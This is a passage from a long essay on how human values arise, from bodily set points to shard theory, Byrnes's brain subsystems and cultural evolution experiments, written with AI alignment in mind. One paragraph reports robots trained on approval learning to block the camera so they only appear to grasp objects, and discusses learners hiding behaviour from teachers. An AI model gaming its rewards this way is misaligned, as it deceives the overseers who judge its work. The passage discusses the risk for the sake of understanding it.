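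Levin's test allows for large differences of degree. A doctor can change what a patient does by giving reasons, but uses drugs or surgery to change what a liver does, and attributing preferences to the liver explains little that its chemistry doesn't. People can tell these cases apart even though no sharp line separates them. If a value is a lasting criterion for judging options, it belongs to the person or the organism, and a liver has only functions. Under Heylighen's broader definition, the liver does have values, but so does each of its cells, and the fact that something has values is then no longer a reason to respect them.

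### What set points reveal

The set points do exist. *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues, 2023) examined blood counts from a Massachusetts hospital network over 20 years. Counts varied only 30% to 70% as much within a healthy person as between people, and nine measurements together distinguished the average patient from about 98% of the others. Each set point is a statistic, the average of a patient's main cluster of readings, so it suggests a regulating mechanism but doesn't identify it.

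These stable levels are poor evidence of preference, however. In the same records, hepatitis is associated with a lower set point for platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. An observer who inferred preferences from stable levels would have to conclude that a hepatitis patient's body now prefers fewer platelets. To call the change damage instead, the observer needs a standard for how the body should work, and the readings don't provide one.

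Miller's standard is what natural selection favoured, and people often reject it, as they do when they use contraception. After a kidney transplant, the patient's immune system attacks the new organ because it is foreign. The immune system is working normally, but doctors have good reason to suppress it, because doing so saves the patient's life. Cancer also poses a problem for the standard. Tumour cells spread because their mutations help them survive and divide, so selection among cells gives them goals too, and Miller writes of their "selfish" agendas. He sides with the body's defences because a tumour harms the body's long-term interests. But that judgement depends on first deciding whose interests count, and the revealed preferences of cells cannot settle that.

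### Experience and endorsement

Bodily states may matter only because of how they affect someone's experience. Ryan Dobson, commenting on Miller's essay, granted that a thermostat has goals but held that the body's values are valuable only because the body mediates a person's subjective experience. On this view, a tumour that causes no symptoms today is still bad for its owner because of the suffering it will cause and the years of life it will take.

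The two views disagree about a case described by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. He argues that when a patient has irreversibly lost the capacity for consciousness, the person has died, though the organism may live on, sometimes with external life support. Its heart still beats, and its other regulated functions may continue. If organs had values that counted in themselves, there would be a reason to maintain them for their own sake. Anyone who sees no reason to maintain them beyond the wishes of the family or the patient's own earlier wishes agrees with Dobson.

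Experience may still be too narrow a test. Dunnington cites Aristotle's view that a woman with no true friends is not living well, even if she believes she has some. A second reply to Miller allows for this by appealing to what people would endorse on reflection. It also explains his verdicts better than body values do. The anorexic girl's organs and the dying patient's organs are all working towards survival, so their "preferences" can't be the reason for feeding one patient and letting the other die. The two patients differ in what they would endorse. An illness has distorted the girl's view of her own body, and if she recovers she will probably be glad that somebody intervened. The dying patient may have thought about the decision for months and put it in writing. Heylighen uses the word autotely for the human ability to choose goals consciously on the basis of one's own values, an ability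 that organs lack.

Miller would point out that babies and comatose patients can't endorse anything either. Their caregivers have to judge what would give them a good life, or what they once wanted, and need to know a great deal about their bodies to act on that judgment.

### A short instruction and a long list of facts

Dobson tried to make the need for knowledge in Miller's argument easier to meet. He suggested that a designer could give an AI a general instruction, roughly that the body is a vital part of subjective experience and must not be destroyed, and let the machine learn the physiology itself. One of Miller's examples is a jiu-jitsu fighter who tells her robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. The robot must know how much force on an elbow will make her give up and how much will tear the joint. Dobson replied that a robot told not to hurt people might hold back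 or refuse to fight.

A machine cannot always refuse to act. A surgical robot has to cut, and the rule "do not damage the body" doesn't specify which damage is worth doing. But the missing information is mostly factual. The strength of a ligament is the same whether or not anybody cares about it, and a machine can look it up, measure it or ask an orthopaedic surgeon. A designer writing down human values would not have to include human anatomy. The thousands of adaptations therefore add much more to the machine's model of the world than to the description of what people value.

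A general instruction also leaves choices open. In another of Miller's examples, a self-driving car is about to crash and can influence which injuries its passengers suffer. Miller, a professor, would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands. A dancer might care more about knees and ankles, and a parent would want the baby in the back seat protected first. These people have much the same anatomy, but their priorities depend on their work and the people they love, so the car needs information about those priorities as well as about anatomy.

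If organs have functions and people have values, much of Miller's practical advice still holds. Facts about the body determine what harms a person, and often the person can't report them. Foy and colleagues found that for some blood counts, the top of the normal range is more than twice the bottom. A patient's count can therefore fall far below its usual level and stay within the normal range, and the patient may feel nothing. A series of blood tests would reveal the drop, but asking the patient or studying their choices would not.

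His conclusion about timing is harder to defend. Physicians kept people alive long before they understood hormones or the immune system, and they still work with large gaps in their knowledge. A machine could do the same if it could detect its own uncertainty and took care over anything irreversible. Complete knowledge of the body also would not have settled what the anorexic girl's assistant should do. Her pulse and electrolytes show how close she is to dying, but whether anyone may feed her against her will depends on how far her refusal expresses her own judgement and how much weight her freedom to refuse should have.

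## The claim that values are learned from a few inborn drives

Several writers on AI argue that a person's genes supply some drives and a brain that can learn, and that nearly everything an adult would call a value forms within that person's lifetime. A newborn's body already regulates its temperature and blood sugar, for example, but the baby has no views on honesty or eating meat. Their main reason is that genes can build a nerve cell that responds to sugar, because every baby has taste buds on its tongue, but it is much harder to see how genes could build a cell that responds to an idea the baby does not have yet.

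### What the genome cannot find

The AI researcher Alex Turner made this argument in 2022 by comparing evolution to engineers who want an AI to care about trees. The engineers might let the AI learn a model of the world and then reward it according to the number of trees in that model. But before training, nobody can tell which of the network's numbers will represent trees, so nobody can write the counting program in advance. Turner thinks evolution faced the same difficulty with the fear of death. A child learns what death is some years after birth, and the concept ends up in a pattern of brain connections that the genome could not have specified beforehand.

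He accepts that genes influence the whole adult brain, much as an engineer who chooses the training data influences the whole network. But he claims they cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. The same reasoning applies to thoughts about family, being swindled or being outranked. Genes can, however, use the senses. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could build a rough detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward.

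Turner argues that at least one of three conclusions must be true. Either evolution found a way for the genome to locate learned concepts that engineers could also use, or it found one that they cannot copy, or the genome has no direct access to the vast majority of the concepts that interest us. He favours the last. He once put the chance that the genome reaches several such concepts at 8%, and later lowered it to 3% because of an old dispute about chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had regarded their pecking as innate, but a critic, Lehrman, pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The dispute is a reason to be wary of calling behaviour innate, but it hardly supports a figure as exact as 3%.

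Turner's more direct evidence comes from people born blind, whose brains develop a very different layout. If genes made people care about one another by aiming a circuit at a fixed place where the concept of a person usually forms, people born blind should care less, and Turner sees no sign that they do. This counts against a circuit with a fixed target, but leaves open one that finds its target in some other way, for instance through the sound of voices.

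Genetic differences between people are correlated with differences in their attitudes. Turner argues that this doesn't refute the claim that values are learned from a few inborn drives, because mathematical ability is also heritable and hardly anyone thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes could affect how quickly a brain region learns, or how its cells first connect, without specifying what it learns.

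### From a juice pouch to a plan

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed shard theory to explain how values could develop if genes supply only simple signals. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in the contexts where it was reinforced. Their example is a baby who likes juice, and *Shard Theory*, a later essay on the Alignment Forum, retells it.

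A baby happens to suck on a pouch of juice, and the sugar triggers a reward. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the reward, a process called credit assignment. The next time a pouch is within reach, the baby is more likely to grab it. If the pouch is across the room, crawling towards it also ends in juice, so the brain strengthens crawling in that situation. Meanwhile, the baby is learning where things are and what happens to them. Eventually, just thinking of a pouch in the kitchen makes a plan to go there more attractive, because the plan includes juice.

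Pope and Turner describe this as the juice shard "bidding" for a plan, by which they mean only that the shard makes the brain more likely to choose plans of a kind that used to lead to juice. They don't mean that the shard is a small agent inside the head. Other shards may make different plans more likely, and the child's choice depends on all the shards active at the time.

Friendship could develop in the same way, according to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked. A friend's smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough visits the person values the friend's company, although no gene refers to friendship. The person wants the friend rather than the reward signal, which only shaped the habit. Yudkowsky makes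 a similar point about evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but left them wanting sweets and sex.

Some of this fits what biologists know about animals. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how separate regions of the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish, promote fleeing, mating or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal through. This is good evidence that behaviours compete, but it does not show that reward created them. According to the Alignment Forum essay, shard theory agrees with research on conditioning, in which animals learn responses to particular situations, but neglects top-down influences, which could make values depend less on the context in which a person learned them.

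People can change their behaviour much faster than reinforcement would suggest. Someone who has enjoyed pork since childhood may stop eating it within a week of reading an argument about the minds of pigs. A proposed amendment to the theory adds a planner that interprets a person's shards. A man who flinches at spiders can regard the flinch as a nuisance and train himself out of it, or conclude that he dislikes spiders and avoid them. A woman brought up on strict rules may come to see them as binding in themselves or as useful for making people happy. In both cases the same history of rewards could produce different values, so the amendment makes the theory more realistic but less able to predict what anyone will value.

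Gandhi's feasts raise the same difficulty. He had come to enjoy meat but still gave it up because he could not bear lying to his mother. Shard theory can explain this by an older and stronger influence from childhood. If he had kept eating meat, the theory could have explained that by the many rewarding dinners. To rule out either outcome, the theory would need a way to measure each shard's strength beforehand, and it does not yet have a mathematical definition of a shard.

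### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, links this idea to specific parts of the brain. He assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes determine its layout and how it learns, but its connection strengths start out random, and its output is useless at first. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem". It contains circuits that evolved for specific jobs, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel brainstem might reward burying nuts, so two similar learning systems end up pursuing different things.

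*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk magazine article about the same division, compares the cortex to an untrained neural network that could equally well learn to drive a car or generate language. Byrnes rejects the similar, popular division between an ancient "reptilian" brain and a modern human one. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts, and fruit flies have a structure that seems to correspond to the learning part.

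Byrnes uses an argument like Turner's to explain why mammals process vision twice. A dark shape expanding overhead usually means a bird is diving, and mice seem to have an inborn circuit that makes them run from it. Genes could not attach this circuit to the visual cortex, because they cannot specify which cortical cells will learn to represent expanding shapes. The brainstem therefore needs rough eyesight of its own, which a region called the superior colliculus provides. On Byrnes's account this duplication is sensible design, though some writers consider it a clumsy accident of evolution. Flies also send smells to two places. Anatomists knew about these pathways before Byrnes explained them, so the pathways support his account less than a successful prediction would.

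Byrnes thinks every motive ultimately depends on the steering part, even though it contains nothing that represents debt, popularity or justice. He imagines somebody insisting that people ought to put pebbles in their ears. The listener keeps asking why, and no answer will persuade them unless it eventually appeals to something they already find motivating. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes therefore has to explain how a learned and unlabelled pattern in the cortex, such as the one that represents an insult, can trigger an inborn reaction.

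### How an old alarm finds a new concept

Byrnes's first example is the fear of spiders. A circuit in the brainstem reacts to small skittering shapes by making the body jittery. The circuit is crude, so it also reacts to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that keeps still. But people also get nervous when somebody just tells them there is a spider behind them, which a visual detector can't explain.

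He proposes that a second mechanism learns to predict the brainstem's reaction from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. He does not commit himself to a formula, but a textbook learning rule shows how this could work:

$$p = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(r - p)\,c_i$$

Here *c* is the activity of each learned concept, *w* is the strength of its link to the alarm, *p* is the predicted alarm, *r* is the brainstem's actual alarm, and *η* is the speed of learning. Suppose *η* is 0.5 and a real spider produces an alarm of 1. After one encounter, the link from the concept "spider" to the alarm rises from 0 to 0.5, and after a second it rises to 0.75. The word "spider" alone then predicts an alarm of 0.75. In Byrnes's account, this prediction can itself set off the bodily reaction, even though no gene specified where the concept would be.

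The rule strengthens the link to any concept that happens to be active, so a person who is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears could learn to fear the singer. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that attention prevents this error. The brainstem's reaction forces attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream, and the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what is in view.

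It is harder to explain how an inborn drive could respond to other people's feelings, because nobody can see them directly. Byrnes suggests that when inborn detectors for faces or voices register another person, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body. If the cortex represents a feeling at that moment, it is probably the other person's, and the steering part can treat it as such. The steering part could then produce a reward when a friend is happy without locating the concepts of that friend or of happiness.

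He uses this to propose a circuit that makes people feel compassion for those they like and spite towards those they hate. He thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked, since it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about them. *Social drives 1*, a follow-up essay, separates the circuit's effects into four streams of reward, called sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Byrnes attributes much of status-seeking and norm-following to the approval reward.

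In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that the reward of approval could keep people enforcing a norm but could not have started them doing so. Sympathy for victims might explain why people first punished harmful acts, but not why they also punish harmless ones, such as dressing unfashionably. Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed that some social patterns begin with causes that aren't social. With this addition, the drive for approval explains why people follow the norms around them but not why those particular norms exist.

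Byrnes is very confident about the division of the brain, the crude detectors and the learned predictors. He is fairly confident about attention and empathy, and much less confident about particular social drives. The circuit for compassion remains a hypothesis, but he suggests that neuroscientists could look for part of it by finding an inborn face detector, tracing its outputs and testing each place they lead to.

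### Values that come through language

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, argues that when people are well fed and warm, rewards from basic drives are too infrequent to settle most choices. People then fall back on asking what they should do, a question they have learned to answer mainly from language. In his view, human values are concepts in a web of associations, which the brain acquires by learning to predict what people say and do. The starting content of these values therefore comes mostly from the surrounding culture.

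A person can know what others call good without wanting it, so Millidge describes two ways these concepts can affect behaviour. First, a person can plan by starting from a description such as "what an honest colleague would do" and working out which actions fit it, much as one might continue a story about that colleague. Second, the cortex sends signals back to the cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to learn from reward. These signals can correct a crude inborn reaction, such as fear at a photograph of a snake. They can also make an abstract idea rewarding, so that the brain trains itself on rewards it has partly created.

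This would explain some untidy features of values. When two ideas keep occurring together, approval of one spreads to the other, so a voter who likes a party's position on one issue may come to like its position on an unrelated one. A convert may go on judging people by the standards of an abandoned religion, because habits of thought can outlast the beliefs that produced them. Millidge presents this account as speculation and says it is almost certainly wrong in many details.

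Millidge and Byrnes disagree about how closely abstract values remain tied to inborn drives. Millidge thinks the tie is loose. Byrnes points to people he has known whom he considers high-functioning sociopaths. They could answer questions about honour and justice correctly but did not care about either, which suggests to him that moral concepts do not motivate people who lack social drives. A couple of acquaintances are weak evidence, and Millidge could reply that concepts need such drives to become motivating but not to stay motivating.

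Behaviour alone may not show whether a learned value still depends on an inborn drive. Gandhi gave up eggs in England because he had vowed to his mother, who was thousands of miles away, not to eat meat, and she counted eggs as meat. On Millidge's account, the concept of a vow had come to motivate him by itself. Byrnes could say that an inborn wish for approval still moved Gandhi, since a learned predictor responds even to the thought of a mother's disappointment.

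### How many drives are there?

Recent maps of the brain cast doubt on the word "few" in the claim that often sums up the case for learning, that a few drives produce everything else. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that classify brain cells by which genes are active. The atlases show the greatest variety of nerve cells deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, where one estimate ran to as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly contain many copies of the same cell types.

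Chen and Macosko explain the pattern using Byrnes's division between learning and steering. A learning system can improve by adding more copies of the same parts, as a neural network does, but each inborn reaction needs its own parts because it deals with a different problem. Even swallowing requires a circuit that works dozens of muscles in sequence while monitoring breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. They expect the steering part to contain hundreds of such small circuits, and they describe its reward function as complex, with aversions ranging from itch and nausea to loneliness and embarrassment.

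These results fit Byrnes's picture but do not independently support all of it. The review has not been peer reviewed, and it credits Byrnes with inspiring the two subsystems and helping with the writing. The whole-brain atlases it relies on describe mice, so they cannot be used to count the cell types in the human hypothalamus, where people may have lost some types and gained others.

Even an exact count of these cell types in humans would not give the number of drives, because many of the cells control breathing or swallowing, which are not values, and a single drive such as hunger may need several types. Stimulation experiments come closer to showing what particular cells do. In rodents, activating specific groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling loneliness. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain has brought on despair,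 shame or extreme generosity.

The human cases suggest that the steering part contains more than hunger and pain. But an electrode that causes shame shows only that the region can set off the feeling, not that it can recognise a shameful act, an ability Turner says the genome could not provide. (One of the patients experienced déjà vu, a feeling of false memory, so the current may also affect parts of the brain that learn.) The human cases and Turner's claim can therefore both be true. There may be a great many inborn reactions, while the situations that trigger most of them in adult life are learned.

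### Faces, snakes and moving shapes

Some behaviour looks like inborn knowledge of particular things. Human babies turn towards faces and speech, chicks follow their mothers, and many people fear snakes without ever having encountered one. If genes could supply the concept of a mother or a snake, Turner's argument would be wrong.

The mistakes young animals make suggest that genes supply only crude detectors. A newly hatched chick follows any large object that moves nearby. This is nearly always a parent, but a chick can also become attached to a human or even a glider. Once it has learned what its own parent looks like, it follows that individual and ignores others. Experience makes the later attachment much more precise than the inborn detector that began it.

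Similarly, a more recent account of the fear of snakes and spiders holds that the visual system is biased towards noticing shapes like theirs, which gives people more opportunities to learn the fear. Psychologists used to think the fear itself was built in. Sexual aversion between siblings also seems to depend on a rough cue, early familiarity, rather than on kinship itself. It develops between children who grow up together and can fail to develop between close relatives who grew up apart.

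Critics of Turner take these cases as evidence that evolution did solve the problem. One commenter on his essay called the solution "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn detector picks out roughly the right thing early in life, the brain learns a better representation of it, and that representation takes over from the detector. Jealousy might develop in stages, beginning with attraction to a particular person and followed by sensitivity to signs that this person is smiling and gazing at somebody else. Turner replied that imprinting depends on things an animal can see, which he had never claimed were out of the genome's reach. He asked what simple signal could reliably indicate being cheated, and he found the candidates he could think of implausible.

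Another critic argued that Turner had overlooked the body. Organisms regulated their energy, temperature and responses to danger long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it learned to predict these bodily states along with everything else, so the thought of an armed stranger automatically triggers the older fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older systems but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

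The two sides differ less than their language suggests. Byrnes's predictors also link learned concepts to old reactions, and he accepts that genes can't specify where those concepts will be. The reaction gets linked to whatever concept accompanied the signal during a person's life. Genes can make some values very likely without containing them, because in an ordinary childhood that concept will usually be the one that helped human ancestors survive. In an unusual childhood it may be something else, as it is for the chick that follows a glider.

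Values with no typical appearance are the hardest to explain through crude detectors. For example, people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Byrnes thinks this desire starts with face-to-face encounters and then spreads to written praise through learned predictions. That is plausible for prestige, but nobody has yet traced such a path in detail for values such as fairness to strangers or respect for the dead.

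### Specifying the drives and the upbringing

If this view is right, a list of finished values is the wrong thing to write down. A designer should describe what produces them:

$$V = L(D, E)$$

*V* stands for a person's values, *L* for the brain's way of learning, *D* for the inborn drives and *E* for everything that happens to the person, including chance events in the growing brain. Two people with identical drives can end up with different values because different things happen to them. A squirrel raised in a human family would not share the family's values, because its drives and way of learning are different.

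The formula's length depends on what *E* contains. Anyone who has descriptions of the learning process, the drives and the experiences can compute the values, so the description length of the values is at most roughly the combined length of those three descriptions. The description of the experiences could be very long even if that of the drives is short. The values will have a short description only if most of those experiences make no lasting difference, so that many different childhoods lead to much the same adult. Millidge thinks that values may not be perfectly specifiable but are highly compressible, and that an AI could learn them much as people do, mainly from language that describes them. But he also says that people distil their values from a massive amount of text and experience, so his argument shows that values can be learned without showing that they have a short description.

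Millidge and Byrnes also draw different practical conclusions. Byrnes wants to work out the human social drives in enough detail to write them as a program, so that engineers could give something like them to a machine that learns as the brain does. Millidge would leave out most inborn rewards, because they often lead people to act against the values they profess, and would have the machine learn from what people say. His method avoids the enormous neuroscience problem of working out the social drives, but it relies on his claim, which Byrnes would dispute, that concepts learned from language can motivate behaviour without much help from those drives.

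Reproducing an upbringing could teach a learner to deceive its teachers, as a reader of Turner and Pope's work pointed out, because people often reward the appearance of good behaviour. Robots trained on human approval have learned to place a gripper between the camera and an object so that they only seem to hold it. The reader thought that children mostly turn out well because the people around them can see through them and hold them to account, but that people might not be able to do this with a more powerful learner. Turner replied that the outcome depends on which thoughts and actions the rewards reinforce, not on whether the learner and its teachers are equally powerful. But the teachers still have to notice what they are reinforcing, and that gets harder as the learner gets better at hiding it.

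A designer would also have to run a recipe of this kind to learn what it implies about a new case. To predict whether a person with certain drives and a certain childhood would break a promise to save a stranger's life, the designer would have to simulate the childhood or find a reliable shortcut. Arbital's scheme of rerunning evolution until it produced something like humanity has the same drawback on a far larger scale.

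## The claim that culture makes values

Byrnes's drive for approval does not explain where norms come from. Researchers on cultural evolution, including Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, argue that norms accumulate over generations somewhat as genetic adaptations do, because people copy some norms more readily than others, and groups with some norms outlast groups with others. A child may therefore learn a useful rule from elders who never understood why it was useful.

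Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, state flatly that values are not innate and that culture and society shape them. Theories of cultural evolution don't require such a strong claim. Before any culture can influence a newborn, the newborn has to be able to learn from other people and care what they think.

### How norms spread and last

A boy who wants to hunt like the best hunter in camp can't tell whether the man owes his success to his arrows, his early rising or his prayers. Copying all three is easier than testing each. He can also avoid judging skill himself by copying whomever other people already defer to, which is called prestige-biased copying. It spreads good techniques quickly, but it also spreads useless habits and the moral opinions of people admired for unrelated reasons.

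People copy majorities too. In a simple model from Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), *p* is the share of a group that follows a norm, and *D*, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. After one round of learning, the share becomes

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive if more than half the group follows the norm and negative if less than half does, so the majority grows. With *D* at 0.5, a group that starts at 60% reaches 91% after eight rounds, while a neighbouring group that starts at 40% falls to 9%. Two groups with the same inborn drives and fairly similar starting opinions could therefore end up with opposite norms.

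Punishment can then keep a norm in place. In a 1992 paper, Boyd and Richerson showed that if people punish those who break a rule, and also punish those who fail to punish, then obeying can be in a person's interest whatever the rule requires. This helps answer a reader's question to Byrnes about why people punish unfashionable dress. It also makes a norm's survival weak evidence that the norm does any good.

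Something else has to favour the useful norms, and Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think it is competition between groups. A group whose norms help its members cooperate may win wars, attract migrants or be copied by its neighbours. Biologists usually doubt that natural selection works on groups, because migration mixes genes between neighbouring groups until the groups differ very little genetically. That objection is weaker for culture, because conformity and punishment often lead migrants to take up local norms.

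A belief can also spread because it leads believers to promote it, whether or not it makes them better off. In an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christian universalism with helping to end slavery, and suggest that universalism owed its success partly to missionaries. Christians who thought that distant strangers were God's children felt obliged to save them from Hell, and so carried the belief abroad.

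The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that "copying" is the right word for how ideas spread. On his account, people mostly rebuild an idea from fragments, and tend to change it into a form that is easy to remember or find plausible. If he is right, some norms recur in many societies because human minds favour them, whether or not those norms benefit the group.

### Fish that pregnant women do not eat

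On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women who are pregnant or breastfeeding avoid eating certain fish and other sea animals, including sharks and moray eels. Large reef predators can carry ciguatera, a poison that builds up along the food chain and survives cooking. These taboos cover the most toxic species. In a 2010 paper, Joseph and Natalie Henrich estimated that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and by 60% while she is breastfeeding.

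The women did not give poison as the reason for the taboos, and some said instead that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. They had learned the rules from older women in the family and from others whom the village respected for their knowledge. The theory predicts this mixture of family teaching and prestige-biased copying. The Henrichs also found taboos with no apparent benefit, and traced some of these to people generalising from one food to others, much as Sperber would expect.

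The fish taboo is good evidence that culture stores information nobody worked out, but weaker evidence that culture makes values. The taboo is a norm that serves a value women elsewhere share, the health of mother and child. The culture supplied a fact about fish in the form of a rule. Someone who learned about ciguatera could replace the taboo with a more exact rule without losing anything the women care about. But if they knew only the stated reason, that shark causes rough skin, they might wrongly conclude that a mother who doesn't mind rough skin can eat shark.

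Culture can change genes as well. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. In several populations that have long kept cattle or camels, mutations that keep the enzyme going into adulthood became common within the last ten thousand years, because milk had become a food for adults. Researchers call this gene-culture coevolution. Henrich and others suggest that norms shaped human motives in a similar way. If people who could not learn the local rules, or felt no shame at breaking them, lost allies and mates, then genes that made people quick to learn rules would have spread. Geneticists have found the mutations behind adult milk digestion but nothing comparable for shame, so the extension to motives remains a plausible guess.

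### Dividing money in fifteen societies

Nearly all the early evidence on how people share money in experiments came from university students. In 1996 Henrich ran such an experiment among the Machiguenga, who farm and hunt in the Peruvian Amazon, and they were much less generous than students anywhere. A dozen field researchers then ran the same experiment elsewhere. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers.

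In the ultimatum game, played only once, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner. The partner can accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. Students offer 40% to 45% on average. Across the 15 societies, 564 pairs played for at least a day's wages (in Lamalera, Indonesia, they played for cigarettes). Average offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera. In no society did proposers commonly make the smallest offer.

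Responses to the offers also differed. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, many of them low. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 9 of the 21 offers worth a fifth of the sum or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half the sum nearly as often as offers of less than half. In their villages, a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at an awkward time, and people often turn such gifts down.

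Two features of the societies accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. Offers were higher where making a living depends on cooperating with people outside the family, as whale hunting does, and where people live in larger, more complex societies and trade more in markets. The researchers ranked the societies on most of these features by standing in a line, each representing the society they had studied, and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings are subjective and that the direction of cause is unknown. Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or fair-minded people may find it easier to trade.

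More tellingly, the individuals who traded most generally did not make the highest offers, though they should have if each person learned fairness from his or her own dealings. Wages, wealth, schooling, age and sex rarely predicted behaviour within a society. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor was a person's village, but the village's distance from the market town made no difference. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian settlement intermarry, and the researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar still offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. These results fit the idea that people take their standards from a group and keep them despite contact with neighbours, but they could also mean that the researchers measured the wrong things about individuals.

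Some samples are tiny (ten pairs each among the Kazakhs and the Torguud Mongols), and procedures varied from place to place. One researcher explained the game to the Aché of Paraguay by comparing it to the way they share the fat of hunted animals, which could have prompted generous offers. But Henrich used the same instructions with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and graduate students in Los Angeles, and got average offers of 26%, 34% and 48%.

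It is harder to tell whether the offers reveal values or only norms. The Hadza share meat but complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak their catch home. A norm enforced by neighbours would explain this behaviour. Three of the societies also played a version of the game in which the partner cannot refuse the offer. The average Hadza offer fell from 33% to 20%, while the average Tsimane offer fell only from 37% to 32%. Fear of refusal may therefore explain a good part of Hadza generosity but only a little of Tsimane generosity.

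### Accidents and intentions

Other experiments concern whom people blame, and whether it matters that the offender meant no harm. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a 2021 review, describes the largest, in which Barrett and colleagues told people in ten societies the same stories about theft, battery, poisoning a well and other wrongs. People in every society gave some weight to the offender's intentions, but how much varied widely with the society and the kind of offence.

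A later study compared Indigenous Yasawa Islanders with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The islanders, whose culture discourages speculation about other people's minds, judged accidental harms more severely than the other two groups did. When the experimenters first had participants focus on thoughts, the islanders' judgements shifted the most. So they can evidently take intentions into account, and the norm seems to affect whether they do so by default.

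This variation is harder for a designer to deal with than the variation in offers. Two legal codes can list exactly the same offences even if one excuses accidents and the other punishes them. Someone who asked people living under each code whether poisoning a well is wrong would get the same answer and miss the disagreement about accidents.

### Are national values drifting apart?

Many social scientists once expected trade, television and rising incomes to spread Western values everywhere. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in repeated rounds since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 respondents in 76 countries to 40 questions asked in every round. For each question, they calculated each country's average answer in each round and measured how much the averages differed between countries.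 If values were converging, these differences would shrink over time.

The spread in answers grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The largest increases were in what the researchers call emancipative values, which put an individual's freedom above obedience to the group. The spread rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%.

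Values have diverged mostly between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries have grown more alike. The divergence has also slowed. Across 33 countries with data from each decade, differences in values grew between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not grow further in the 2010s. Growing wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, and both became more accepting of homosexuality, but acceptance rose faster in Canada and the gap widened by half.

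A national average can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of an older generation and 20% of a younger one prize obedience. As the older generation shrinks from three quarters of adults to one quarter, the average falls from 50% to 30%. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which used the first five rounds of the same survey, compared birth cohorts as well as countries and dates. It found that emancipative values were rising, and the trend continued in the 2011 to 2014 round. After forty years, every adult under 58 has come of age since the start, so generational replacement can change the average a lot even if people's values hardly change after youth.

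Scholars disagree about why the West moved furthest. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and two colleagues proposed that medieval marriage law was the cause. The Western Church forbade marriage between cousins, eventually even distant ones, and this broke up clans into small households whose members had to deal with strangers. The researchers compared 24 psychological measures with how long a population had been exposed to the Church and how strong its kinship ties were. Populations with longer exposure were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The pattern also appeared among regions of Europe and among people with different family origins living in the same country, which makes it less likely that present-day laws or incomes produced it.

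If this is right, the Church's marriage policies changed what people want, though the bishops who imposed them did not intend that. But the Church did not choose its territory at random, and what drew it to a region could have affected the people there in other ways. Jackson and Medvedev mention the policies as one candidate explanation, along with Athenian democracy, the Enlightenment and the Reformation.

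### Most disagreement is between compatriots

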